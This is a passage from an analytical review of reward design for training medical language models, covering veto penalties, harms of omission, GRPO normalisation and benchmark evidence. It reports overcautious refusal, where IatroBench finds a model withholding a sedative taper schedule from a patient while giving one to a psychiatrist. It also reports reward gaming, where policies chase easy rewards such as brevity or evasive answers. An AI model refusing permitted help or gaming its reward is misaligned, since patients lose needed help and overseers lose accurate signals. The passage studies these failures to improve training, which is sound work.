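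The meaning of "meets the criterion" also changes within ProMedical. In the formula, S3 counts the veto criteria that an answer fails to satisfy, which suits a criterion such as "does not claim clinical experience". In the judge's instructions, however, each veto is an error, and the judge must write "Adheres" if the answer has committed it. The software has to reverse these verdicts before using the formula, or it would penalise answers for avoiding errors.

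### What belongs on the veto list

The penalty applies only to the mistakes on the list, however strict it is. Geng and colleagues describe vetoes as a safeguard against severe hallucinations and toxic advice. In their case studies, answers are vetoed for impersonating a doctor in the prenatal and fertility cases and for asserting a diagnosis in the pancreatitis case.

A veto works best for a mistake that is never necessary in a good answer and that a judge can point to in the text. Impersonation meets both conditions. Patients don't need a language model to invent a career, and false credentials make any wrong advice in the same answer more persuasive. In the prenatal case, though, the advice was correct, so the immediate danger to the couple was small.

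The veto on asserting a diagnosis is harder to defend, because how confident a model should be depends on the evidence. The rule could also train the model to be vague when a firm statement would make a patient act sooner.

Counting violations also leaves no way to partly penalize a borderline item, such as the pressure-lowering drops in the glaucoma case. The system must treat the drops either as harmless or as a mistake that outweighs the rest of the answer.

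The list's omissions matter more. The rubric for the suicidal student includes a veto on encouraging self-harm, but naming a crisis helpline is only an essential criterion. An answer that meets every other essential criterion but names no helpline therefore passes the veto and loses 0.15. If L is 1.5, that answer scores 0.85, while an otherwise perfect answer that gives the helpline but claims to come from an experienced psychiatrist scores −0.50, although few clinicians would rank it below the first.

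The fertility case treats omissions the same way. The rubric lists a formal disclaimer as a required safety protocol, but omitting it only lowers the completeness score. An answer to the man with chest pain could explain heartburn and heart attacks correctly, say nothing about an ambulance, and still pass every veto of this kind, because it contains no false or forbidden statement.

### Harms of omission

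Medicine distinguishes harm by commission (doing the wrong thing) from harm by omission (failing to do the right thing). In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both in written medical advice. They built 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, they listed the actions a physician might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions.

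The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

As a baseline, Wu and colleagues also calculated the result for advice that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of the NOHARM cases, a higher rate than any model's. Empty advice contains no false statement, forbidden drug or invented credentials, so it would pass any veto list that covers only harms by commission. It would score 0 under ProMedical's reward, higher than an excellent answer with one violation.

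The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated. The automatic grader was strict and often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist replying to a colleague might leave to that colleague. The questions also came from physicians whose patients were mostly non-urgent outpatients, so the figures do not apply directly to a frightened patient at home, though such a patient is less likely than a physician to notice an omission.

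Rubric writers could turn a serious omission into a veto. For chest pain, the criterion might be "leaves out emergency care" or, in the visible form preferred in InfiMed-ORBIT's instructions, "presents the symptoms as something that can wait". The visible form is easier to judge, but it misses an answer that doesn't mention timing. Rubric writers could also keep the omission in S1 and cap the score, so that an answer that doesn't advise calling an ambulance can't exceed 0.3 however many other criteria it meets. Vetoes on omissions have to be specific to the case, since advising an ambulance is essential for this man but unnecessary for someone with a blister.

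Wrong verdicts matter more when an omission is a veto. In the suicidal student's case, the evaluation gives the answer only partial credit for leaving out KIRAN, a national helpline in India, although the answer as printed includes KIRAN's number. At a weight of 0.15, this mistake changes the score very little, but if the omission were a veto, the same mistake would have ranked a good answer to a person in danger below an empty one.

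### Overcautious answers

A policy can also avoid violations by withholding help. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 scenarios and scored harm by commission from 0 to 3 and harm by omission from 0 to 4. In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, his GP will not prescribe the drug, and he has ten days of pills left. Stopping abruptly can cause seizures, so he asks for a schedule for reducing the dose.

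Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers, but it provided one every time a psychiatrist asked about such a patient. The average omission score was 2.0 for the patient's version of the question and 0.2 for the psychiatrist's.

All five refusals still warned against stopping suddenly, listed emergency signs and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. Ten days is also too short for a safe full reduction, according to the benchmark's own reference answer. A cautious physician might defend much of what the model told the patient, but would probably not give a colleague a plan and leave the patient without one.

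Gringras compares this with defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because the law penalizes them more for omitting a test than for ordering one too many. If a reward penalizes harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, a model that is unsure does best by refusing.

ProMedical's formula makes it possible to calculate when that happens. Suppose that a full answer has a quality of 0.9 and a probability p of receiving a violation, rightly or wrongly, while a bland referral to a doctor has a quality of 0.2 and no risk. The full answer has the higher expected reward only if

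0.9 − L × p > 0.2, or p < 0.7 / L.

With L at 1.5, the full answer is better than the referral as long as the risk is below 47 per cent. The limit falls to 14 per cent with L at 5 and to 7 per cent with L at 10. With an infinite penalty, the referral would be better at any risk above zero. A penalty slightly above 1 + b is enough to rank safety first, so a larger one doesn't make the ranking more protective, but it does make evasive answers more attractive.

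IatroBench is weaker as evidence of how common overcaution is. Gringras, a physician, wrote all the scenarios alone and designed them so that caution would conflict with the patient's needs. Claude Opus assigned the main scores, so it graded its own answers. Across five models, it gave omission scores 0.38 points higher for patients than for physicians, while a separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found a gap of 0.22. For Claude Opus's own answers, Gemini found a gap of only 0.06.

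The two graders also scored omissions differently. Gemini gave an omission score of zero to 86.6 per cent of the answers that Claude Opus scored at 1 or more. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so careless grading alone does not explain the difference. Gringras traces it to the rubric, which caps a refusal's harm score at one point if the refusal directs the user to usable help. Adding a criterion for omissions is therefore not enough, because the scores also depend on whether its wording counts a polite referral as help.

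Overcaution can also mean doing too much. NOHARM's simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection lists a visit to the emergency department as inappropriate, along with opioids and advanced scans. A policy that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would waste people's time and money and expose them to needless tests. A veto on missed emergencies therefore needs to be paired with a criterion that penalises unnecessary emergency referrals.

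### Graded severity or a flat veto

ProMedical's S3 counts violations regardless of severity. Suppose two answers to the glaucoma patient both have a quality of 0.90. One claims to come from an eye specialist and says the symptoms "confirm" a new attack. The other makes no such claims but recommends atropine. The table compares a flat penalty of 1.5 per violation with invented penalties of 0.1 for mild, 0.5 for moderate and 4 for severe violations. The false credentials count as moderate and the overconfident wording as mild.

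| Answer | Violations | Flat veto | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a specialist, "confirms" the attack | 2 | −2.10 | 0.30 |
| Recommends atropine | 1 | −0.60 | −3.10 |

The advice that could blind the patient scores higher under the flat veto. It also ranks higher under ProMedical's lexicographic order, because it has one violation and the other answer has two.

NOHARM scores both kinds of harm on one scale. Physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. An answer should recommend actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower, while ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. The error is moderate for ratings of 8 and 2, and mild for 7 and 3. On this scale, calling an ambulance for the man with chest pain would presumably be a 9 and asking about his medicines a 7, so failing to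 mention the ambulance would be as severe an error as recommending a dangerous drug.

Graded penalties can still guarantee that a severe violation outweighs everything else. If quality is capped at 1.2 and lesser violations can subtract at most 1.5 in total, the worst answer without a severe violation scores −1.5. A severe penalty above 2.7 then keeps even the best answer with a severe violation below −1.5. Designers could also compare answers on severe violations first, then on moderate ones, and only then on proficiency. The constrained training behind Safe RLHF allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, so omissions and overcaution could each have a separate limit.

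The case for a flat veto is that it is easier to write and apply. People only have to agree on whether an answer crossed a line, and they have no mild category in which to put an awkward violation. Any grade below a veto also brings back the trade-off that the veto was meant to remove, since a persuasive answer can score well enough elsewhere to offset a 0.1 penalty. Geng and colleagues report lower safety accuracy when they replaced their veto with a softer penalty, although they used a plain weighted penalty, not a set of grades with a veto at the top.

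Severity ratings are also noisy, as Wu and colleagues concede. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down one grade. This rule prevents one overcautious rater from turning a minor error into a veto, but it also lets one physician who underestimates the danger of atropine downgrade that error. If the score were used as a training reward, the policy could then offset part of the penalty by explaining glaucoma better.

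## What the combined score does during reinforcement learning

GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so the size of a safety penalty matters only relative to those other rewards. A score that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy badly. The calculations below, for groups of four and eight answers, apply the formulas to invented scores and are not results from training runs.

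### One step with four answers

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the patient who once had acute glaucoma. Three are safe, with qualities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The fourth explains the disease best, with a quality of 0.95, but it recommends atropine, so a penalty of 1.2 reduces its reward to −0.25. The mean reward is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The table also shows the results for a penalty ten times as large.

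| Answer | Reward, penalty 1.2 | Advantage | Reward, penalty 12 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, quality 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Safe, quality 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Safe, quality 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Recommends atropine, quality 0.95 | −0.25 | −1.71 | −11.05 | −1.73 |

With the smaller penalty, training makes the three safe answers more likely and the fourth much less likely, as intended. The larger penalty barely changes the fourth answer's advantage, because it also increases the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of G has a very large penalty L, its score falls below the mean by about L × (G − 1)/G, and the standard deviation is about L × √(G − 1)/G. Dividing removes L and leaves an advantage of about −√(G − 1). For four answers this limit is −1.73, and the smaller penalty gives an advantage within 0.02 of it.

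With the larger penalty, the safe answers' rewards still differ by 0.10, but GRPO divides these differences by 5.13 instead of 0.46. The gap in advantage between the best and worst safe answers shrinks from about 0.4 to 0.04, so the policy learns almost nothing from this group about which safe answer is better.

If an empty answer with a quality of 0 replaces the third answer, its advantage is −0.73 with a penalty of 1.2, so training makes it less likely. With a penalty of 12, its advantage is +0.46, so training even makes it more likely. Large penalties therefore favour evasive answers by lowering the expected score of a full answer, which risks the penalty, and by reducing how much an evasive answer's poor quality affects its advantage.

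Leaving out the division would restore the effect of the penalty's size. The fourth answer's advantage would then go from −0.79 to −8.89, and the safe answers would stay 0.10 apart. Some newer versions of GRPO leave out the division, but this can cause other problems. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, the figure was 0 per cent. The experiment had no safety penalty, so it shows only that removing the division can make training with several rewards less reliable.

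### When the penalty cancels

If all four answers recommend atropine, each loses 1.2 points. The mean drops by 1.2 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are the same as if all four answers were safe. Answers with qualities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 get advantages of 1.17, 0.65, −0.39 and −1.43. A penalty of 12 would give the same advantages. Because every token shares its answer's advantage, training reinforces the sentence about atropine along with the good explanation around it.

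One safe answer in the group prevents this. If seven of eight answers have a violation and the penalty is very large, each of the seven gets −0.38 and the safe one gets +2.65. The policy therefore learns from the penalty only when a group contains both safe answers and answers with violations. If violations occur independently, this happens in the following share of groups of eight, the size ProMedical uses.

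| Share of answers with the violation | Groups that contain both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The penalty works best on mistakes that the policy makes about half the time. It provides little training signal for rare mistakes and none for mistakes that the policy always makes. ProMedical's GRPO run uses 10,000 questions, so a mistake that occurs once in a thousand answers would appear in about 80 groups in one pass. The reward model detects about 87 per cent of violations, so it would flag the mistake in about 70 of those groups.

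A policy that always poses as a doctor would need a different remedy. Fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning on examples without invented credentials could make some of its answers safe, and GRPO could then reinforce those.

### A veto on answers is not a veto on the policy

ProMedical's penalty is meant to put an answer with a violation below every safe one. Reinforcement learning, however, aims for a high average reward, and it changes habits that affect many answers at once. Suppose a policy picks up the habit of naming a specific drug and dose. This raises the quality of every answer by 0.10, but in 5 per cent of answers the drug is dangerous for the patient. With a penalty of 1.2, the average reward changes by

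0.10 − 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04.

The habit raises the average reward even though every dangerous answer scores below every safe one. It would do so at any violation rate below 0.10/1.2, or 8.3 per cent. The guarantee covers only comparisons between two answers, so it does not limit how often the policy should produce dangerous ones.

The calculation assumes that the policy can't distinguish patients who are at risk from those who aren't. If it can, the best strategy is to name the drug only for patients who aren't at risk, and the penalty favors learning to distinguish them. The problem is most serious when the danger depends on information the policy lacks or has not learned to detect, such as which drugs are in a compound cold medicine.

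A penalty of 12 would increase the habit's average deduction to 0.60, far more than the gain in quality, so the habit would no longer increase the expected reward. GRPO can still reinforce it because it rescales the rewards in each group first, so it does not maximise their plain average.

In a hypothetical group of eight answers, four have the habit and four do not. Those without it have a quality of 0.80, while those with it have a quality of 0.90 and a 5 per cent risk of a violation.

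- In 81 per cent of such groups there is no violation. The standard deviation is only 0.05, so answers with the habit get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.
- In 17 per cent there is exactly one violation. At a penalty of 12, the dangerous answer gets −2.65, the other three with the habit get 0.39 each, and those without it get 0.37. The four answers with the habit average −0.37.

The average advantage of the habit is about +0.74, weighted by how often each type of group occurs and including the rare groups with more violations. Training therefore strengthens the habit. An infinitely large penalty would only change the −0.37 to −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives small gains in quality a lot of weight in groups without violations, and it limits the effect of a severe violation when one occurs.

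Real answers also differ in quality for other reasons, which weakens the effect. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, the advantage of the habit in groups without violations would drop from 1 to about 0.45. That would still outweigh the negative advantages in the other groups.

A limit on expected cost, as in Safe RLHF, instead fixes the acceptable rate of violations and lets training adjust the penalty. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average of 0.01, a policy that always uses the habit has an expected cost of 0.05, five times the limit. Training then raises the penalty until it exceeds 0.10/0.05, or 2 points per violation, and the habit no longer raises the combined score.

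Such a limit doesn't ban the habit either, since a policy that used it in one answer in five would have a violation rate of exactly 1 per cent. But with a limit, physicians can see and dispute the rate, and it doesn't rise when violations earn more reward. The limit also has to be compatible with GRPO, because if the rising penalty goes into the total reward before the division by the standard deviation, the effect of each violation levels off, just as it does with a large fixed penalty.

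### Normalising each reward separately

The problem with the penalty is an example of a general problem with summing rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that when several rewards are summed before normalisation, the one that varies most can dominate the advantages. In the group with a penalty of 12, nearly all the variation comes from the penalty.

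A sum also doesn't show where the points came from. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish between combinations of rewards that have the same weighted total. With ProMedical's formula, GRPO therefore cannot distinguish points for proficiency from points for bonuses.

Liu and colleagues' method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps by computing a separate advantage for each reward within the group before taking their weighted sum. It then normalises these sums across the batch of questions, so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards. This second normalisation doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

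The next table applies all but the last step of the method to the four glaucoma answers. Safety is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Quality alone | Safety alone | Sum, equal weights | Sum, safety weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, quality 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| Safe, quality 0.80 | −0.39 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Safe, quality 0.70 | −1.43 | 0.58 | −0.85 | −0.28 |
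| Recommends atropine, quality 0.95 | 1.17 | −1.73 | −0.56 | −2.29 |

The safe answers' scores now stay well apart. With equal weights, though, the dangerous answer ranks above the weakest safe one, because normalisation has removed the large penalty that kept it at the bottom. Doubling the safety weight moves the dangerous answer back below all the safe ones.

If safety is a yes-or-no score, any safety weight above √(G/2) puts every unsafe answer in a group of G answers below every safe one. This is because two normalised quality scores in the group can differ by at most √(2G), while the normalised safety scores of a safe and an unsafe answer differ by at least 2. For a group of eight, the weight has to be greater than 2. A team that replaced GRPO with GDPO and kept equal weights could therefore lose the safety veto without noticing.

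Normalising the safety and quality scores separately does not solve cancellation. If every answer recommends atropine, the safety scores are all equal, so their advantages are zero and only the quality scores affect the update.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but not on medicine. In the tool-use experiment, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The mathematics experiments gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers of no more than 4,000 tokens. With either algorithm, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to earn the length reward, which was easier, within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined.

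Changing the weights did not reliably fix this. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent.

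Medical rewards could use the same idea, since a warm tone is probably easier to learn than correct dosing. An answer could earn its bonus for empathy only if it had no violations and met a minimum level of proficiency. This would prevent bonuses from making up for missing essentials below that level, which ProMedical's formula allows.

### Quark's fixed scale and changing weights

Xu and colleagues had to combine rewards with very different scales for Alibaba's medical system, including yes-or-no rules and scores from reward models. If, for example, a correctness score has a standard deviation of 2.0 and a check for proper citations has one of 0.4, a typical difference in correctness counts five times as much in a plain sum as one in citations, even if nobody intended that ratio.

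Before GRPO starts, their method has the initial policy answer a set of validation questions, and it records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. It then rescales every later reward with these fixed values:

scaled reward = clip((reward − initial mean) / initial standard deviation, −d, d),

where d limits extreme values and might be 5. Xu and colleagues keep the values fixed because the policy changes quickly early in training. If the scale changed too, the same answer could get a different reward from one step to the next.

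Even with the scaling, several good scores elsewhere could offset a rare but dangerous mistake, because the clip limits the penalty. If the initial policy commits a certain violation in 1 per cent of its answers, a yes-or-no score for that violation would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A violation would then score almost −10 after scaling, which the clip cuts to −5 when d is 5. At that setting, the clip reduces the penalty for every violation that the initial policy commits in fewer than about 4 per cent of answers.

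The rewards also need weights. Xu and colleagues first tried to make every reward contribute equally to the total by lowering the weight of any that contributed more than its share and raising the others. This made training oscillate. The policy learned formatting quickly, so the formatting reward's weight fell and the weight of the harder medical rewards rose. But the policy couldn't yet improve much on these, and its formatting got worse, so the formatting reward's weight rose again. Between steps 200 and 400, the model's use of image search also dropped sharply.

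Their final method multiplies a base weight for each reward by three factors:

- **Difficulty** is exp(a × max(0, target − current score)). It raises the weight of a reward that is far from its target, and returns to 1 when the policy reaches the target.
- **Pessimism** is exp(b × max(0, 0.5 − average confidence)). It raises the weight when the policy does badly on a reward, after the method has converted the scores to values between 0 and 1.
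- **Redundancy** is 1 / (1 + the sum of the absolute correlations with the other rewards). It lowers the weight of a reward that mostly repeats the others.

With a at 1, a target of 0.8 and a current score of 0.3, the difficulty factor is 1.65. With b at 2 and an average confidence of 0.3, the pessimism factor is 1.49. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with two other rewards give a redundancy factor of 0.56. Together, the three factors raise the weight by about 37 per cent.

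Xu and colleagues introduced the pessimism factor because averages can hide rare but fatal errors. Their formula, however, uses the batch's average confidence. If 95 per cent of answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 5 per cent have 0.1, the average is 0.86, well above 0.5, and the factor stays at 1. The factor changes when the policy does badly on a reward in general, but a few dangerous answers aren't enough to change it. The weights also don't prevent cancellation, because GRPO still compares the combined rewards within each group.

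Senior physicians compared the trained models on 100 difficult cases, including rare diseases and patients with several illnesses, without knowing which model had written each answer. The model with the three factors made 9 severe errors, the one with equal contributions made 21, and a third, which combined equal contributions with instruction fine-tuning, made 13. The difference between 21 and 9 is probably not due to chance, but the difference between 13 and 9 easily could be. The comparison didn't include a model with ordinary fixed weights, so it shows that the new method was better than an unstable one but doesn't show that changing weights are necessary.

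Removing the factors one at a time gives some evidence about what each does. Without the difficulty factor, the honesty score fell during training instead of rising. Without the pessimism factor, the practicality score worsened late in training.

### Filtering questions and criteria

InfiMed-ORBIT removes uninformative groups before training. The policy writes several answers to each question, and a judge checks them against every criterion. Wang and colleagues keep only questions with an average score in a middle range, because the policy has little left to learn from questions with very high scores and consistently fails those with very low scores. A second filter removes criteria that most of the answers already meet.

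During training, the method also skips any group in which the highest and lowest rewards are nearly equal. Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero would turn tiny differences, including errors by the judge, into large advantages. If eight answers score 0.80 and a wrong verdict adds 0.01 to one of them, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would give the only safe answer in a group of eight.

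These filters save computation and reduce noise, but they don't separate safety from quality, because the reward is still a plain sum of points. If all eight answers in a group contain the same dangerous advice, the group still passes the last filter as long as the answers differ enough in other ways.

The question filter may also discard cases that matter for safety. If every answer to a question is dangerous, the average score can be low enough that the filter removes the question. This loses little at first, because a penalty shared by every answer would have cancelled out anyway, but the policy then has no chance to produce a safe answer to that question later in training.

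The filter for criteria has a similar weakness because its formula does not treat negative criteria separately. If making a mistake counts as meeting a negative criterion, as it does in the reward, the filter removes the criteria that penalise the policy's most frequent mistakes. If a mistake occurs in 90 per cent of answers, 57 per cent of groups of eight would still contain at least one answer without it, so the policy could have learned from the criterion. Applying the filter only to positive criteria would avoid this.

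Between training stages, Wang and colleagues return to the best version of the policy so far and raise the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's word choices more varied. They do this to encourage exploration, but it could also reduce cancellation, since a more varied group of answers is more likely to contain a safe one.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO compared

Geng and colleagues compared three training algorithms using ProMedical's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. PPO and GRPO use new answers that the policy generates during training. On ProMedical-Bench, overall accuracy was 72.05 per cent with DPO, 74.20 with PPO and 76.39 with GRPO.

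Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO did worst because it can't explore beyond its fixed pairs, and that PPO's training was unstable. DPO avoids one difficulty with the penalty because it uses only the order of two answers, not the penalty's size, but it is still subject to cancellation. If both answers in a pair have one violation, ProMedical ranks the more proficient one higher, and DPO reinforces that answer, including its violation.

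The differences between the algorithms are small. If the figures come from the benchmark's 795 questions, each has a margin of error of about 3 points, so GRPO's lead over PPO could be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the figures measure, because GRPO's scores for proficiency, excellence and safety (90.85, 92.80 and 90.26) are identical to those Geng and colleagues report elsewhere for their reward model, which judges answers and does not write them. The same doubt applies to their test of a plain weighted sum as the GRPO reward, which scored 81.50 on safety, compared with 90.26 for the version with the veto. The lower score is consistent with how weighted sums work, but the matching numbers make the result weak evidence about the safety of the answers that the trained policy writes.

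## Evidence that training on these rewards improves medical answers

A reward model can rank answers accurately and still fail to improve a policy trained on it. Direct evidence of improvement requires comparing the policy's answers with those of the model before this training, or of a policy trained on a different reward. Most studies make this comparison on HealthBench, where a language model grades answers against physicians' criteria.

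Two studies used blinded physicians instead. One tested Alibaba's Quark system on 100 difficult cases. The other, *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations with simulated patients. The table also includes Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter medical model that learned from generated rubrics in simulated consultations.

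| Study | Starting model | Reward | Compared with | Test and grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Judge with a rubric | Judge without a rubric | HealthBench, language model | Up to 31% higher, relative |
| Wang and colleagues (InfiMed-ORBIT) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Points for generated criteria | Untrained model | HealthBench Hard, language model | 27.5 against 7.0 |
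| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Physician-edited rubrics | Untrained model | HealthBench Hard, language model | 22.9 against 5.2 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Rubrics from principles | Untrained model | HealthBench Hard, language model | 33.4 against 15.0 |
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | ProMedical-RM with safety penalty | Three other reward sources | HealthBench, language model | 53.64 against 46.27 to 47.41 |
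| Jin and colleagues (MR-RML) | Qwen model, 32B | Sum of scores for quality dimensions | Other models | HealthBench and its Hard subset, language model | 62.7 and 44.7 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 32B model | Generated rubrics | Other models | HealthBench and its Hard subset, language model | 60.1 and 34.7 |
| Xu and colleagues (Quark) | Alibaba's medical model | Several rewards with changing weights | Rewards with equal contributions | 100 difficult cases, blinded physicians | 9 severe errors against 21 |
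| Liévin and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Rubric scores minus penalties | Untrained model | 97 simulated consultations, blinded clinicians | Preferred in 87.6% |

All these results favour the trained policy. A comparison with the untrained model measures the effect of the whole training run, including any effect that further training on medical questions would have had under another reward. A comparison with a policy trained on a different reward is more informative about the rubric reward itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, both policies learned from a judge's ratings, but the judge had a rubric for only one of them. The 31 per cent gain they report is relative and comes from the best version of their method. A rise of 8 points, from 26 to 34, would also be a gain of 31 per cent.

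MR-RML and Baichuan-M2 have high absolute scores. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison of released models, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8 on HealthBench and 31.6 on the Hard subset. But a final score also reflects the model's size and earlier training, so it can't be credited to the reward alone.

A high HealthBench score doesn't guarantee a high score on other medical tests either. LLMEval-Med has 2,996 questions drawn from health records and expert-designed scenarios. On its safety and ethics questions, Baichuan-M2 scored 63.8, slightly below the 66.1 scored by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which wasn't trained on these rewards. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is about an eighth the size of Baichuan-M2 and scores almost 20 points lower on HealthBench.

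Health-SCORE's general criteria can also serve as a reward, but they cover only health data tasks. Good results from training on them would therefore be weak evidence that the model recognises emergencies.

### ProMedical's policy

Geng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO separately on four rewards. The model trained on ProMedical's reward scored 53.64 on HealthBench, compared with 47.41 for the reward based on InfiMed-ORBIT's method and 46.27 for each of the rewards based on Gunjal and colleagues' method and on UltraMedical's original preferences. On ProMedical-Bench, the scores were 76.39 for ProMedical, 71.8 for Gunjal and colleagues' method, 70.2 for InfiMed-ORBIT and 69.5 for UltraMedical.

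ProMedical beats the next best reward by 6.2 points on HealthBench and 4.6 on its own benchmark. The larger lead on HealthBench is encouraging, because a method usually does best on a test built by the same process as its training data. A 6-point difference is also too large to be chance on a benchmark of 5,000 conversations. But the experiment doesn't show which part of ProMedical's design was responsible, because its reward differs from the others in its rubrics, labels and safety penalty.

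The figure with these results omits the untrained Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show how much any of the four policies improved. Other models in the same family allow a rough estimate. Lyu and colleagues list Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 40.6 on HealthBench and Qwen3-32B at 46.1. If the untrained 8-billion-parameter model falls between them, ProMedical's training added between 7.5 and 13 points. The policies trained on the three other rewards scored 46 to 47, so those rewards may have added very little.

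The gains of 22.3 and 21.7 per cent in Geng and colleagues' abstract match ProMedical-RM's lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B in scoring existing answers, so they are not evidence that the trained policy gives safer answers.

The abstract also describes the policy as comparable to the best models on the UltraMedical benchmark, but the experiment in the paper appears to test how well models choose between existing answers.

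It is also unclear how the policies were scored on ProMedical-Bench. The paper describes two uses of the benchmark, checking a given answer against a criterion and choosing the better of two given answers. Both test a model that judges answers. A policy writes new answers, for which the benchmark has no expert labels, so a person or an automated grader must have graded them separately.

Only one experiment compares a ProMedical policy with an earlier version of the same model. Geng and colleagues trained a model for Chinese medical tasks on 40,000 medical questions with checkable answers, using ProMedical-RM as the reward. The policy scored higher than its fine-tuned starting point on all seven subtasks of MedBench, a Chinese benchmark. The gains ranged from 5.0 per cent to 28.9 per cent, with the largest in psychiatric question answering. ProMedical-RM had learned mostly from English criteria,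 so the result suggests that it can guide training in another language. But the experiment did not include a policy trained on the same questions with another reward, so part of the gains could come from the extra training itself.

### When another team runs the method

Most of the results in the table come from the teams that invented the methods. Geng and colleagues' comparison is a partial exception, because they had to apply two rival methods themselves. When they did, Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics led to the same HealthBench score as UltraMedical's ordinary preference labels, and InfiMed-ORBIT's rubrics led to a score only 1.1 points higher. Both results are much weaker than those in the original papers.

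Geng and colleagues' comparison isn't a strict replication of Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, which used a different starting model and compared the method with a judge that had no rubric, not with UltraMedical's labels. A team also has less reason to tune a competitor's method than its own. InfiMed-ORBIT beats Gunjal and colleagues' method on HealthBench but loses to it on ProMedical-Bench. Only ProMedical's first place is the same on both benchmarks, although Geng and colleagues write that the ranking of the methods is the same.

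In the outside test reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, every rubric reward lowered the policy's score on physician-consensus criteria. This doesn't refute the gains above, since the criteria, the judge or the length of training may explain the different outcome, but it shows that the gains are not guaranteed.

Scores from different papers are also not exactly comparable, because testing differs between them. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores 7.0 points on HealthBench Hard in Wang and colleagues' tests and 5.2 in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little, but both teams report far larger gains of about 20 points.

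### What physicians' edits add

In the most useful experiment on the value of physicians' work, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 7,034 questions with different versions of the rubrics: GPT-5.1's drafts, those drafts after physicians had edited them, and rubrics that GPT-5.1 generated from the 119 principles. They used Qwen3-32B to score the answers in every run because it agreed with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, on 87.6 per cent of 11,446 verdicts, almost as often as a model seven times its size did.

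Training on the draft rubrics raised the score on HealthBench Hard from 5.2 to 21.2, and training on the edited rubrics raised it to 22.9. The drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained, and the remaining 1.7 could be noise. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 questions has a margin of error of almost 2 points.

The edits made more difference on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 40.6 to 46.9 with the draft rubrics and to 51.0 with the edited ones. The edits account for about two fifths of the total gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that physicians removed ambiguous and mistaken criteria, which gave the policy a more accurate reward.

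On LLMEval-Med's safety and ethics questions, the policy scored 66.1 before training, 85.3 after training with the draft rubrics and 81.7 after training with the physician-edited ones. These scores do not support the idea that the edits made the policy safer, although Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The physicians may have removed cautious wording that this test rewards, or the 3.6-point difference may be noise.

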